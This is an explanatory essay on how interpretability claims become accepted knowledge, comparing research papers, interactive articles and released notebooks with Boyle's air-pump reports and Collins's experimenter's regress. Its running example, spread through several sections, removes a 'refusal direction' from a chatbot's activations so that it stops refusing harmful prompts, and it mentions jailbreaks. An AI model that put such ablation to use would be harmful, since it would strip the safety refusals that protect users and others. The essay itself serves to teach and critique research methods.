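# How interpretability claims become accepted knowledge among AI researchers

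## Interpretability claims and the idea of virtual witnessing

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain what happens inside a neural network, the kind of program behind chatbots and image recognisers. Developers design a training process that adjusts a very large number of parameters, rather than writing the network's rules themselves, so the resulting abilities come without an explanation. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes the search for an explanation as reverse engineering, in which researchers break the network into parts, hypothesise what each part does, and test those hypotheses. A finished claim might be "this part of the network detects harmful requests".

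Most researchers who believe an interpretability claim never ran the experiment. They read a paper, perhaps looked at some figures, and made up their minds. Historians of science have studied the same situation in the air-pump experiments of the 1660s. One of them, Steven Shapin, coined the term *virtual witnessing* for what happens when a report gives readers so full a picture of an experiment that seeing or repeating it feels unnecessary. Extending the term to neural networks is an analogy, not an established thesis, and parts of the analogy fail.

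### A network with two neurons

A chatbot that refuses harmful requests receives text as a list of numbers, which a stack of layers transforms step by step into a reply. An *activation* is one of the numbers a layer produces for a given input, and a *neuron* is the unit that produces it. Real layers have thousands of neurons, but suppose a layer in this chatbot has only two, and a researcher records the activations of both while the chatbot handles four prompts and refuses only the first.

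| Prompt | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | 0.6 × neuron 1 + 0.8 × neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for help with a burglary | 7 | 1 | 5 |
| Request for a recipe | 4 | −3 | 0 |
| Piece of computer code | 8 | −6 | 0 |
| Line of French poetry | −4 | 3 | 0 |

Neither neuron gives the refusal away. The first is most active for the computer code and the second for the poem. Researchers call a neuron *polysemantic* when it responds to several seemingly unrelated things, and Sharkey and colleagues recount how the discovery of such neurons undercut early attempts to read networks one neuron at a time. (The best-known explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that networks overlap more features than they have neurons.)

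The weighted sum in the last column does much better, giving 5 for the burglary and 0 for everything else. It measures how far the activations point in one particular direction. Researchers usually use *feature* to mean something like this, a property of the input that the network represents, often as a direction in its activations. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on causal reasoning in interpretability, instead define a feature as just a subspace, such as a line or plane among the possible activations, and further evidence is needed to show whether it means anything. A *circuit* is a set of connected components that together carry out one computation. Here it might consist of one part that responds to talk of crime, another to requests for instructions, and a third that combines the two and makes a refusal more likely.

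Some tools observe activations without changing them. A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to predict a property from activations. Given enough prompts labelled "refused" or "answered", it could learn the weights 0.6 and 0.8 and a cut-off between 0 and 5. A *sparse autoencoder*, or SAE, is a second network that needs no labels. It rewrites each set of activations as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. For example, it might rewrite the burglary's (7, 1) as 5 × (0.6, 0.8) + 5 × (0.8, −0.6). The first entry is the refusal direction, and the second also appears in the recipe and the code. Somebody still has to inspect the prompts that go with each entry and give it a name, which is a hypothesis even though it rarely looks like one on a chart.

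Other tools interfere with the network. *Ablation* switches a component off. To remove the refusal direction from the burglary's activations, the researcher subtracts (3, 4), which leaves (4, −3), the same numbers as the recipe's. In a network this small, the chatbot would then have to treat the burglary as a recipe. A real network has thousands of other numbers that stay untouched, so the researcher has to run it and see whether the refusal stops. *Steering* adds a direction. The researcher adds (3, 4) to the activations for the computer code and sees whether the chatbot starts refusing innocent programmers. *Activation patching* copies an activation from one run into another. For example, the researcher replaces the code's (8, −6) with the burglary's (7, 1) and watches the output.

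### Three strengths of claim

These tools yield different kinds of evidence, and a claim can easily go beyond what its evidence supports. Joshi and colleagues sort claims by the three rungs of computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causal questions. Their example is also refusal. Here, *h* stands for the activations at some layer and *y* for the outcome, refusal or compliance.

The bottom rung is correlation, which means that knowing *h* helps to predict *y*, or p(y | h) ≠ p(y). Researchers can test for this by training a probe, using only recorded activations and labelled prompts. If the probe succeeds, they can say that refusal is decodable from the layer, but not that the layer computes refusal. An earlier layer might represent some other property, such as the presence of crime vocabulary, that affects both this layer's activations and the final answer by separate routes.

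Claims on the middle rung concern whether changing *h* changes *y*. The researcher sets the activations to a chosen value h̃ and compares p(y | do(h := h̃)) with the ordinary rate of refusal, or with the rate under some other intervention. The "do" means that the researcher imposed the value rather than observed it. Ablation, patching and steering all give evidence of this sort, which supports a statement such as "intervening here changes refusal on the prompts we tried". It does not establish that this is *the* refusal mechanism, or that the result will hold for new jailbreaks, the prompts with which users trick a model past its refusals. The difference between this rung and the one below matters in practice. Joshi and colleagues cite cases in which a probe predicted a property accurately, but steering along the same direction did not reliably change behaviour.

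Claims about a particular case are at the top. For example, after a user has tricked the chatbot into helping with a burglary, a researcher might claim that a certain change to its activations would have made it refuse that prompt. Medicine can't test such claims directly, because nobody can go back and withhold the drug from the same patient. A researcher with a network can rerun the same prompt with altered activations, provided that any randomness in the reply stays fixed.

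That makes the top rung easy to reach for one prompt and one exact change of numbers. But people usually want to know whether the model would have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful. To answer that, the researcher must already know that the altered numbers stand for "harmful" and for nothing else. Joshi and colleagues hold that counterfactual claims remain largely unverifiable without controlled supervision, which in practice means data in which the concept varies while other things stay the same. They also find that papers often describe bottom-rung evidence in the language of the higher rungs.

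So a reader needs to know which rung of the ladder a claim is on. The reader also needs some assurance, which the ladder can't provide, that the experiment happened as the paper describes and that the researchers didn't pick prompts to make the result look better. Boyle had to give his readers the same kind of assurance about his experiments.

### Boyle's pump and Boyle's prose

Robert Boyle, a son of the Earl of Cork, had money for instruments and wanted to study air by removing it from a vessel. Shapin and Schaffer (1985), in *Seeing and Believing*, describe the machine that Robert Hooke and an instrument maker built for him in 1658–1659. A glass globe of about thirty quarts sat on a brass cylinder containing a piston with a leather top. The operator opened a stopcock and wound the piston down to draw air out of the globe. He then closed the stopcock, took out a valve, and forced the piston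 up to expel the air, repeating the process with more effort at each stroke.

Boyle's air pump also leaked. He sealed the joints with salad oil, a special cement, and a mixture of pitch, resin and wood ash. He repaired cracked glass with a stinking paste of quicklime and cheese scrapings.

In the experiment he most wanted to do, Boyle lowered a tube of mercury into the globe, with its open end in a dish of mercury. The column was about 29 inches high. Boyle thought that air pressing on the mercury in the dish held the column up, so pumping the air out should bring it down. After a quarter of an hour, the column had dropped to about an inch above the dish and would fall no further. Boyle attributed the remaining inch to leakage.

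Few people could check Boyle's air-pump experiments, because Europe had fewer than ten such pumps in the decade after the invention. Yet Boyle held that an experience only one man had witnessed was not yet a matter of fact, so he needed other witnesses. Shapin (1984), in *Pump and Circumstance*, describes three ways in which he got them. First, he performed trials before an audience and named the respectable people in it, such as the three mathematical professors, among them Christopher Wren, who watched the mercury fall. Second, he published instructions so that others could build a pump and repeat the work. This mostly failed, and Boyle admitted years later that he had heard of only one or two working pumps besides his own. The third way was virtual witnessing, in which people became witnesses by reading about an experiment. Shapin considers it far more important than the other two because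 it put no limit on the number of witnesses.

Shapin calls the pump Boyle's *material* technology, his way of writing the *literary* technology, and his rules for how philosophers should treat each other and each other's claims the *social* technology. The three depended on one another. In interpretability, the counterparts would be the models and the software for examining them, the papers and figures, and the habits of review and criticism that determine who has to answer whom.

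Boyle's literary technology was laborious. He warned readers that he would be "somewhat prolix", and he wrote long sentences with many clauses so that the circumstances of a trial came across all at once. His engravings showed one particular pump, with shading, and in one case a dead mouse inside the globe. He also reported failures. Two smooth marbles that clung together should have separated once the air was removed, but they didn't, and Boyle again blamed the leaky pump. According to Shapin, accounts like this reassured beginners whose own pumps malfunctioned and showed readers that the author wasn't suppressing awkward results.

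For the refusal direction, the equivalent would be a list of the prompts on which steering did nothing. A paper that shows ten striking successes without explaining how its authors chose them gives the reader a vivid picture but very little assurance. Reporting failures is no guarantee either. Shapin points out that no report can include every circumstance that might affect an experiment, so even Boyle's candid reports were selective.

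Boyle also separated what he saw from what he thought caused it. He described his observations confidently, used "perhaps" often when discussing their causes, and left a visible gap on the page between the two. An interpretability paper can do the same by reporting the change in refusals in one place and arguing elsewhere that the direction represents harmfulness. Boyle didn't always follow his own rule. He sometimes called his main explanatory idea, the "spring" (elasticity) of the air, a hypothesis, but Shapin shows that he treated it as a matter of fact. The phrase "the refusal feature" similarly makes it easy to treat an interpretation as an observation.

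### Hobbes's objections

The philosopher Thomas Hobbes thought the whole programme was a mistake, and said so in a dialogue of 1661. Shapin and Schaffer set out his case in *Leviathan and the Air-Pump*. One of his complaints was that the experiments weren't public. About fifty men met at Gresham College in London, and its master decided who came in, so Hobbes saw their testimony as no different from any other private testimony.

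Hobbes also argued that the pump didn't do what Boyle supposed. He claimed that air was so fine a fluid that some of it would always slip past the piston, so the globe was never empty, and that a violent wind circulating inside could explain the results. More generally, an apparatus has theory built into it, and a critic can always challenge that theory and offer another explanation of what everyone saw. Hobbes even held that long series of experiments were useless, since one phenomenon and sound reasoning about motion should be enough.

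Hobbes's argument about leaks has held up rather well, unlike that last one. When Boyle and the Dutch natural philosopher Christiaan Huygens redesigned their pumps, they changed the things Hobbes had criticised: the seal around the piston, the contact between leather and metal, and the bending of the cylinder. Meanwhile, the experimenters kept him out of their discussions.

Hobbes's general point applies to interpretability with little change. Somebody who ablates a neuron by setting its activation to zero assumes that zero means "off". If the activation is never zero in normal operation, the network may break down simply because zero is an unusual value, and the experiment then shows little about what the neuron does. This is a reason to ask what else could have produced the result, though not a reason to stop doing ablations.

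### Tacit knowledge and the experimenter's regress

Boyle's writing let readers picture his pump, but Shapin and Schaffer found nobody in the 1660s who built one from the text alone. Everyone who succeeded had seen a pump at work or had help from somebody who had. The sociologist Harry Collins found the same in modern physics. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) follows the spread of a new kind of gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in 1970. By the summer of 1971, seven British laboratories had built one or were trying to. Nobody Collins spoke to had succeeded from written sources alone. The laboratories learned through visits, telephone calls and hiring people, and even then they often failed.

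Some of the obstruction was deliberate. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article was "always enough to show that you've done it" but never enough to let anyone else do it. More often the builders had *tacit knowledge*, skill that a person has but can't write down, and didn't know which details mattered. One laboratory received equations for the shape of the electrodes and the impression that they had to be machined very precisely, which it found impossible. Another British laboratory filed the shapes roughly from templates, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked.

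The laser builders could easily tell when a laser worked. In *Changing Order*, Collins turned to a case where success was harder to recognise, the search for gravitational waves. The physicist Joseph Weber reported that he had detected them, but other groups found nothing. Either there were no waves to find or the other groups' detectors were no good. A good detector is one that gives the correct result, but the two sides disagreed about what the correct result was. Scientists need a correct result to know that the instrument works, and a working instrument to know that the result is correct. Collins called this circle the *experimenter's regress*.

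Collins concluded that only an agreement from outside the experiment breaks the circle, but this is disputed. Perovic (2017), in *Experimenter's regress argument, empiricism, and the calibration of the Large Hadron Collider*, contrasts his view with that of the philosopher Allan Franklin, who holds that physicists have a reasonable way out because they can calibrate the instrument by feeding it a known signal and seeing whether it responds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics* add that the laser study doesn't support the regress, since Collins himself granted that nobody doubted when a laser was working. The gravitational-wave dispute did end. Nautilus recounts that by 1975 physicists agreed that Weber's claim was unsubstantiated, and judges his critics' results far more credible than his.

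Franklin seems to have the better argument where a known signal exists. Boyle's dispute with Huygens shows what happens without one. In December 1661 Huygens removed the dissolved air from some water, stood a tube of it in his pump and pumped out the surrounding air. The water stayed up when it should have fallen. Huygens took this as a sign that his pump was excellent, but Boyle concluded that it leaked, and the English sent word that they "question not his Ratiocination, but only the stanchness of his pump". No English pump produced the effect in 1662. It appeared in London only in July 1663, after Huygens had come over and worked on the pump with Hooke. Boyle then accepted that the effect occurred but continued to argue about its cause, and he never published an account of it.

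Researchers who use a sparse autoencoder can be in much the same position. They judge the autoencoder to be good because its features make sense, then trust the features because they came from a good autoencoder. Calibrating it in Franklin's sense would require a network whose contents researchers already know, for instance because they put them there.

### Four ways to repeat a result

"It replicated" can mean several things, and fields use the phrase differently. Suppose a paper reports that removing the refusal direction cuts refusals on a hundred harmful prompts from 95 to 10.

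*Reproduction* means running the original code, data and model again to see whether the results are still 95 and 10. *Robustness* means that the drop survives, on the same model, changes that ought not to matter, such as a different random seed, reworded prompts or a stricter definition of refusal. *Replication* means testing the same claim with new code, data or models, usually by a different team. *Generalisation* means that the finding holds beyond the original case, for example in other models or languages.

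A result can pass one of these tests and fail the next. Joshi and colleagues cite work in which ablating a circuit suppressed a behaviour on the test set, but the circuit proved brittle when the inputs changed. A failed replication on a new model is probably the hardest outcome to interpret. The original claim may have been wrong, or it may have been true only of the original model, and a reader can't tell which from the failure alone.

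### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

Like Boyle's readers, readers of an interpretability paper must judge from the page whether something happened and whether they have been told enough about it. This is the strongest part of the comparison, and the apparatus is the weakest. Boyle and Huygens argued for more than a year about whether their two pumps were equally good. Two researchers who download the same *open-weight* model, one whose trained parameters anyone can obtain, avoid this argument because they have the same object, apart from small numerical differences between computers. They can also stop the model at any layer, change one number and start it again. Sharkey and colleagues stress that no biological system allows that degree of access and control. Shared code also records some details that would otherwise remain tacit knowledge, which the laser builders could not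 send each other as a file.

If the original code contains a mistake, an exact copy repeats it, so everyone who runs it gets the same wrong number and may find the agreement reassuring. The code also doesn't record the directions that the researchers tried and dropped, or why they chose a particular layer and set of prompts.

When a company keeps its model private, however, outsiders are worse off than Boyle's readers were. A rich enough sceptic could build an air pump, and the air in The Hague was the same as the air in London, but outsiders have no access to the company's model. They can repeat the experiment on an open-weight model, which shows whether the finding generalises to that model but can't settle whether the company's original report was accurate. Shapin, in *The House of Experiment*, treats the threshold of a laboratory as a limit on who can have the knowledge made inside it,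 and keeping a model private sets a strict limit of this kind. A company can give chosen outsiders access, as the Royal Society did with Huygens. Readers would then have better witnesses than the company's own staff, but they could still ask, as Hobbes did, who chose them.

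## Interactive articles: letting readers inspect the evidence

Boyle had only long sentences and shaded engravings to turn absent readers into witnesses. Interpretability researchers can publish on the web, where a figure can hold hundreds of examples and readers can choose which ones to look at. An *interactive article* is a web article whose figures let readers explore the data or the model behind a claim in this way. The main journal for the format was Distill.

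### Distill and "Research Debt"

Chris Olah and Shan Carter, then at the research group Google Brain, were the founding editors of the journal Distill, which launched in March 2017. Nielsen (2017) announced the journal in a post, also titled *Distill*, on the blog of the start-up investor Y Combinator. He complained that most academic journals were stuck in the early 1900s. He wanted articles that combined explanation, code, data and interactive visualisations, and he thought "readers" was no longer the right word for people who would be working directly with models. Distill was otherwise fairly conventional. It told prospective authors that its articles were peer reviewed and read by tens of thousands of people.

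Two days after the launch, Olah and Carter (2017), in *Research Debt*, explained why they thought such a journal was needed. They argued that researchers put too little work into explaining their ideas, which makes more work for everyone who comes later. If N researchers want to understand one another, and each spends *a* hours explaining their own work and *b* hours understanding each colleague's, then each spends *a* + *b*(N − 1) hours in total. In a field of 50 people, with 10 hours for explaining and 2 for understanding, that is 108 hours each. If everyone spent 20 hours explaining, and this halved the effort of understanding, the total would fall to 69. As a field grows, understanding other people's work takes up most of this time, so people specialise to protect themselves and the field fragments.

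Olah and Carter called the missing work *research debt* and the work of clearing it *distillation*. They thought distillation could be as hard as the original discovery, because a good explanation often changes the idea. Plenty of people wanted to do it, but they couldn't build a career on it because it didn't count as a real research contribution. Olah and Carter hoped a journal would get it recognized as one.

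A good explanation makes even a false claim easier to follow, so understanding a claim isn't the same as having good reason to believe it. Good explanations do help critics, who can't challenge a claim they don't understand, but someone still has to supply evidence worth criticising.

### The case for curve detectors

Distill's most thorough attempt to let readers inspect the evidence was a series called Circuits, which ran from March 2020 to April 2021. Its main subject was InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories. Many researchers took it for granted that such networks contain neurons with a meaning people can state, while others suspected that the networks relied on texture and imperceptible patterns. The opening essay, *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), used a test case that sceptics might accept, a family of neurons in an early layer that seemed to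 detect curves. Nearly everyone agreed that networks detect edges, and a curve is only a little more complicated.

Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) then devoted a whole article, *Curve Detectors*, to ten of these neurons. They had expected the work to take a week, but it took months. They split "this neuron detects curves" into four claims: that the neuron fires because of curves themselves, rather than something that tends to accompany them; that it responds to curves of many sizes and colours; that it has no other significant function; and that the family as a whole covers every orientation.

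In one experiment, a program adjusted the pixels of an image until a neuron fired as strongly as possible. The result was always a curve, even when the program was also set to produce varied images. Everything in such an image is there because it made the neuron fire more, so the images are evidence of what causes the neuron to fire, though only at the extreme end of its range.

Cammarata and colleagues took one neuron, which fires in only 11% of cases, and sampled pieces of photographs at every level of activation. Strong activations came from clear curves, weak ones from curves that were too flat or slightly turned, and the most negative ones from curves facing another way. Many of the strongest examples were clocks, so the neuron might have been a clock detector. In the article, readers can check this by clicking from the photographs to pictures of the shapes that influenced the neuron,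 which are curves. The researchers computed these pictures by multiplying the activations in the previous layer by the connecting weights.

Cammarata also labelled more than 800 of the images by hand, without seeing the activations, as curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves or unrelated. The labels separated well by activation. But strong activations are very rare, and when the researchers scaled the labels up to the whole dataset, most curves seemed to fall where the neuron fired weakly or not at all. They attributed this partly to labelling errors. They also proposed weighting each activation by its size, arguing that a strong signal affects the rest of the network more. An activation of 30 that occurs three times then counts as much as an activation of 1 that occurs ninety times. On this measure, curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of the neuron's activity. The researchers deserve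 credit for publishing this result, which is much less impressive than a page of perfect curves.

Staring at hundreds of curves gave Cammarata afterimages, and he could no longer tell whether he was seeing faint curves or imagining them. Pictures of the shapes that influenced the neuron showed curves in some images where he hadn't noticed any. He and his coauthors concluded that the neuron was better than he was at spotting curves in these images. They may be right, but this looks like a small case of Collins's regress, because they used his labels to test the neuron but trusted the neuron when the two disagreed. A second person who hadn't been staring at curves would have helped.

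Drawn images avoid the problem, because whoever draws a curve knows that it's a curve. They are the known signal that Franklin would use to calibrate an instrument. Some simple drawings raised activations to 24 standard deviations above the average for photographs, and colour made little difference. Corners produced a weaker response, which grew as they became rounder. The same charts show that the detectors are also fragile, since barely visible changes to a drawing could change the activation by several standard deviations.

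For the claim about orientation, the researchers rotated photographs and plotted each neuron's response as a *tuning curve*. As a photograph turns, one neuron's response fades and its neighbour's rises.

The remaining evidence comes from inside the network. Olah and colleagues display the weights that connect simpler curve detectors to the full ones, and the strong positive weights lie along the shape of a curve. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) went further and built replacement detectors, setting the weights of an artificial network by hand according to their own account of how the originals work. The hand-built neurons responded to drawn curves of various sizes and orientations much as the originals do. This is probably the best evidence in the series, since a vague account wouldn't have produced a working detector.

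| Evidence | What a reader can look at | What the reader still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset examples | Images from across the activation range, with the shapes that influenced the neuron | That the sampling was random and one author's labels were sound |
| Tuning curves | Each neuron's response as the image turns | That the rotated photographs were typical |
| Synthetic images | The response to each combination of curvature and orientation | That no shape the authors left out works as well |
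| Weights | The connections between selected neurons | That the many small weights nobody has explained don't matter |
| Hand-built replacement | Artificial and original responses side by side | That similar responses come from the same mechanism |

The weight diagrams also simplify the connection by leaving out a step between its two operations that sets negative numbers to zero. Olah and colleagues say so in a note. They also concede that the evidence doesn't rule out some rare second kind of image that makes the neurons fire.

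One chart in *Curve Detectors* shows two large gaps in the family of curve-detecting neurons, although the text presents the family as covering every orientation. The paper attributes the gaps partly to other neurons that respond to curves in two orientations at once. The chart gave later researchers a problem to work on. Four years later, *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reported that a sparse autoencoder trained on the same network had found more curve features, including some that fall in gaps between the known neurons.

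### Distill stops and Anthropic takes over the style

Distill announced a one-year break in July 2021 (Distill, 2021) and now calls it indefinite. Its volunteer editors were worn out. On some early articles, they had spent more than 50 hours helping with diagrams and prose, and then had to decide whether to accept the result. When they published their own articles, critics took it as a sign that the journal existed to promote its editors. The editors also did not think the journal had achieved its purpose, because they believed that liberal institutions took good interactive work seriously wherever it appeared and that conservative ones remained unpersuaded.

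Distill's editors also doubted that peer review catches many errors. They argued that the audience for most papers is a handful of researchers, the same people journals ask to review them. Reviewers had worked far harder on Distill's discussion articles, where their criticism counted as a contribution in its own right. So the editors recommended self-publishing most work and concentrating review on important and controversial papers.

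Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and employed Olah by then, also began publishing interactive articles on its own website, the *Transformer Circuits Thread*. The first articles date from December 2021, and the team notes on the site that it would previously have submitted them to Distill. They kept the interactive style but moved from image models to transformers, the type of network behind chatbots. No outside editor decides what appears on the site. Distill's editors had worried that an article on one organisation's own site would look as if it belonged to that organisation, and the articles on the Thread do look like Anthropic's.

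The articles vary a good deal in status. Long papers appear beside short notes, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) asks readers to treat its results like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. A reader who follows a link straight to a polished figure could easily miss that request.

### Witnesses with names

Two early articles on the site ended with signed comments from outside researchers, several of whom had repeated the experiments. The authors took the idea from Distill and invited the commenters themselves.

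The March 2022 article on induction heads described a component that helps transformers continue repeated text. If "Potter" followed "Harry" earlier in a passage, then when "Harry" appears again, an induction head looks back to "Potter" and makes it more likely to come next. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, reported that his group had found such heads in small models. The group replaced each head's attention pattern with an idealised one and measured how much of the head's contribution survived. For the helper head that looks one word back, 99% survived. For the induction head itself, a simple idealised pattern recovered about 65%, and one that also matched longer sequences recovered another 10%, leaving about a quarter of the head's contribution unexplained.

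Tom Lieberum, a master's student in Amsterdam, applied the article's definition of induction heads to GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, two publicly available families of models, and found candidates in both. He also made an interactive page where readers could look at every attention head. Both comments support the claim that induction heads exist, but neither tested the article's more ambitious hypothesis that these heads are the main way models learn from the text in their prompt.

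The September 2022 article on toy models of superposition drew more replications. It used networks small enough to train quickly, in which the authors could observe features overlapping. Researchers at Redwood, DeepMind and OpenAI replicated some of the main plots, as did Spencer Becker-Kahn of the Future of Humanity Institute and Marius Hobbhahn, a doctoral student in Tübingen. The article describes the replications as fully independent, with new code that the researchers wrote from an early draft. Boyle never obtained comparable replications with his pump. But the authors had already discussed preliminary results with the commenters, and may have passed on some tacit knowledge in those conversations.

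Some comments did more than confirm the results. The Redwood group found that the results looked quite different with another activation function, the rule that turns a neuron's input into its output. Tom McGrath of DeepMind worked out an exact solution for the smallest case, in which two features share one dimension. He found an arrangement in which the network gives both features nearly the same weight and so confuses them. The authors replied that they hadn't realised this could happen with uncorrelated features.

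As with Boyle's professors, the commenters' names and affiliations are part of the evidence. They did much more than Wren, who only watched the mercury fall. But the authors chose them, and a list of successful replications doesn't show how many people tried. The commenters also came from a small circle of researchers. Neel Nanda, who commented on the toy models as an external researcher, was a co-author of the induction-heads article. Adam Jermyn, then independent, wrote his comment with one of the toy-models authors and was on Anthropic's team the following year.

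Hobbes complained that the experiments at Gresham College were not open to the public. That complaint has less force against interactive articles about small networks, which take little compute to train, so sceptics can repeat the work themselves. It has more force against articles about Claude, because outsiders can't obtain the model's parameters.

### Looking past the chosen examples

An interactive figure still contains only what its authors chose to include. In March 2024, Olah and Jermyn argued in *Reflections on Qualitative Research* that this selection sometimes doesn't matter. They look for a *signal of structure*, a pattern so complex that neither chance nor the instrument could have produced it. Hooke's picture of cells under a microscope passes this test even if he looked at hundreds of uninteresting things first. They argue that the weights between curve detectors pass too, however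 one interprets them. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a photograph that influenced a network, are more doubtful because much of their structure may come from the photograph.

Olah and Jermyn also think numbers can mislead as badly as pictures. Their team tried a change to sparse autoencoder training that looked promising on summary statistics, and found out that it wasn't only when they inspected the features. Still, they admit it's very easy to fool oneself with qualitative work.

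Their defence of the striking example works for claims that something exists, but many interpretability claims are about what is typical, and there it fails. *Zoom In* introduced superposition with a single circuit, in which a car feature spreads over dog neurons. Cammarata now writes in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that it was the only such circuit he ever saw.

Online browsers let readers check whether the examples in a paper are typical. OpenAI Microscope was a collection of neurons from image models, showing dataset examples for each neuron and the artificial images that excite it most. A reader who suspected that the curve detectors were unusual could look up neighboring neurons. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) used a sparse autoencoder to extract features from a small language model. Links above the paper's author list let readers browse all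 of these features. The website Neuronpedia hosts similar pages for models from several developers.

Readers can run a crude but useful test by opening entries in the feature browser at random. If an article describes a dozen clear features but eight out of ten random ones make no sense, the dozen were probably picked for their clarity. The browser's makers still decide which texts to run through the model and which examples to show, and those decisions can mislead even a reader who browses for hours.

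### The BERT illusion

Researchers often show the examples that activate a neuron most strongly, but the neuron may behave quite differently when it fires weakly, which it does far more often. *Curve Detectors* therefore sampled examples from the whole range of activations. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* did too, drawing random images from ten equal intervals between zero and each feature's maximum activation.

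Sampling the whole range doesn't help if the dataset is too narrow. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) examined which sentences activated individual neurons in the final layer of BERT, a language model from 2018. Each neuron's sentences seemed to share a single, simple concept, but when the researchers turned to other datasets, the same neuron appeared to mean something else. They concluded that the neurons encode something far more complex, and that the illusion is general and reproducible in BERT.

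For example, the first neuron in the imaginary two-neuron chatbot had an activation of 7 for the burglary, 4 for the recipe and 8 for the computer code. A researcher with a dataset of household questions would find the burglary at the top and might conclude that the neuron detects crime. A colleague with a dataset of programming questions would conclude that it detects code. Both could publish an honest page of examples, and a reader could study either page at length without finding the mistake.

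Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) is one example of how later work has responded. It studies neurons that predict one particular next word, which the researchers expect to behave more consistently than most. They drew their text from the Pile, a large collection of many smaller datasets, and each set of top examples came from at least two of these, which is better than one but still not many. They concede that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its maximum only in, say, ordinary prose, and they leave weaker activations to future work.

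Even if a pattern holds on every dataset, it is only a correlation between the text and the neuron's firing, the lowest rung of Pearl's ladder of causation. The artificial images of curves are stronger evidence because they show that curves make the neuron fire. They don't show how its firing affects the network's answer, and to test that, researchers have to intervene on the neuron.

A 2026 post on Neuronpedia describes a project that combines browsing with intervention. Two researchers pick individual weights at random from a small language model with few connections, set each one to zero, and measure how much the model's predictions change. They then read examples from different bands of effect size and try to write a short program that predicts when the weight matters. Because the program can be tested on new text, it is much easier to prove wrong than a label under a row of examples.

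### Whether readers judge better

Nobody seems to have tested whether interactive figures help readers of interpretability articles tell true claims from false ones, or even whether they improve understanding. Distill's editors pointed to a large readership and positive informal comments, but these show only that people liked the articles. The BERT neurons would suit an experiment. One group of readers could explore a neuron's top sentences from a single dataset on an interactive page, while another group read the same sentences in a plain list. Both groups would then say how sure they were of what the neuron meant. If the first group were more confident, the interactive format would have made readers surer of a false interpretation.

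## Released code and notebooks: running the analysis again

Readers of an interactive article can explore only what its authors put into the figures. If they have the code, prompts and model, they can rerun the whole analysis, change part of it, and see whether the result changes. Interpretability researchers often release this material as a *notebook*, a document that mixes text with code a reader can run and edit. Running the notebook unchanged is called reproduction, and even a flawed procedure can produce the same result every time.

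### What a stranger needs

Suppose again that removing a refusal direction cuts refusals on a hundred harmful prompts from 95 to 10. To reproduce those numbers, an outside researcher needs the exact version of the model's weights, the same hundred prompts, and details of how the prompts were prepared, such as the template wrapped around each one. The code has to include the steps for finding and removing the direction, and the rule for counting a reply as a refusal. She also needs the versions of the software packages and the *random seed*, the number that fixes the code's random choices, such as which prompts were used to calculate the direction.

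Releases often have mundane faults. *Automatic computational reproducibility checks with Metacheck* (The 20% Statistician, 2026) lists several common ones, including missing files, paths to folders that exist only on the author's computer, and files renamed without updating the code. Software updates can also break older code. According to the *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook*, the developers of TransformerLens, a library for examining language models, made breaking changes after renaming it, so some older code needs the older version.

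Psychology has better figures than interpretability on how often rerunning a published analysis reproduces its results. Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio (2026), in *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science*, describe a project by the Institute for Replication in which 67 teams tried to reproduce 64 articles from one leading journal. When teams started from the authors' final dataset, 39 (58.2%) reproduced everything, but only 19 (28.4%) did so from the raw data. Raw data were fully available for fewer than half the articles. Teams often found the final analysis easier than working out which data the authors had excluded and how they had built their variables.

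Among packages with a clear README, the file that explains the package's contents and how to run it, 87.5% were fully reproducible from the final data. The rate was about 50% both for packages with an unclear README and for those with none. Brodeur and colleagues point out that the groups are small and that people who write clear instructions may also write better code.

In interpretability, the closest thing to raw data is the unfiltered set of prompts. If the hundred harmful prompts were filtered from three hundred, a notebook containing only the hundred would reproduce the figures of 95 and 10 exactly, and nobody running it would learn about the other two hundred.

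### Following one number through a notebook

Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", GPT-2 Small predicts "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (2023) attributes this to a circuit of 26 *attention heads*, the parts of a transformer that move information from one word to another. This is the most studied circuit in any language model, and readers can repeat much of the analysis in a web browser with TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo* notebook.

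Activation patching is one of the main tools of interpretability research. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) explains that it takes three runs. The researcher first runs the original sentence, where the right answer is "Mary", and saves the activations. She then runs a corrupted sentence, in which the second "John" becomes "Mary" and the right answer becomes "John". Finally, she runs the corrupted sentence again but replaces one head's activation with the one saved from the original. If the model's prediction shifts back towards "Mary", that head carries something important.

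To measure the swing, she uses *logits*, the raw scores that the model gives to possible next words before turning them into probabilities. Let LD be the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". The effect of the patch is

(LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD original − LD corrupted).

If LD is 4 for the original sentence, −4 for the corrupted one and 0 after the patch, the effect is 4/8, or 0.5, which means that patching the head restored half of the model's preference for "Mary".

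Someone who reruns the analysis knowing only that the original result was 0.5 could easily get a different number. They have to load the model before patching anything, and *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) includes code that shows how many settings this involves. One setting adds a special marker to the start of every prompt, which moves each word along by one position. Without the marker, a patch meant for the second "John" would land on the word next to it.

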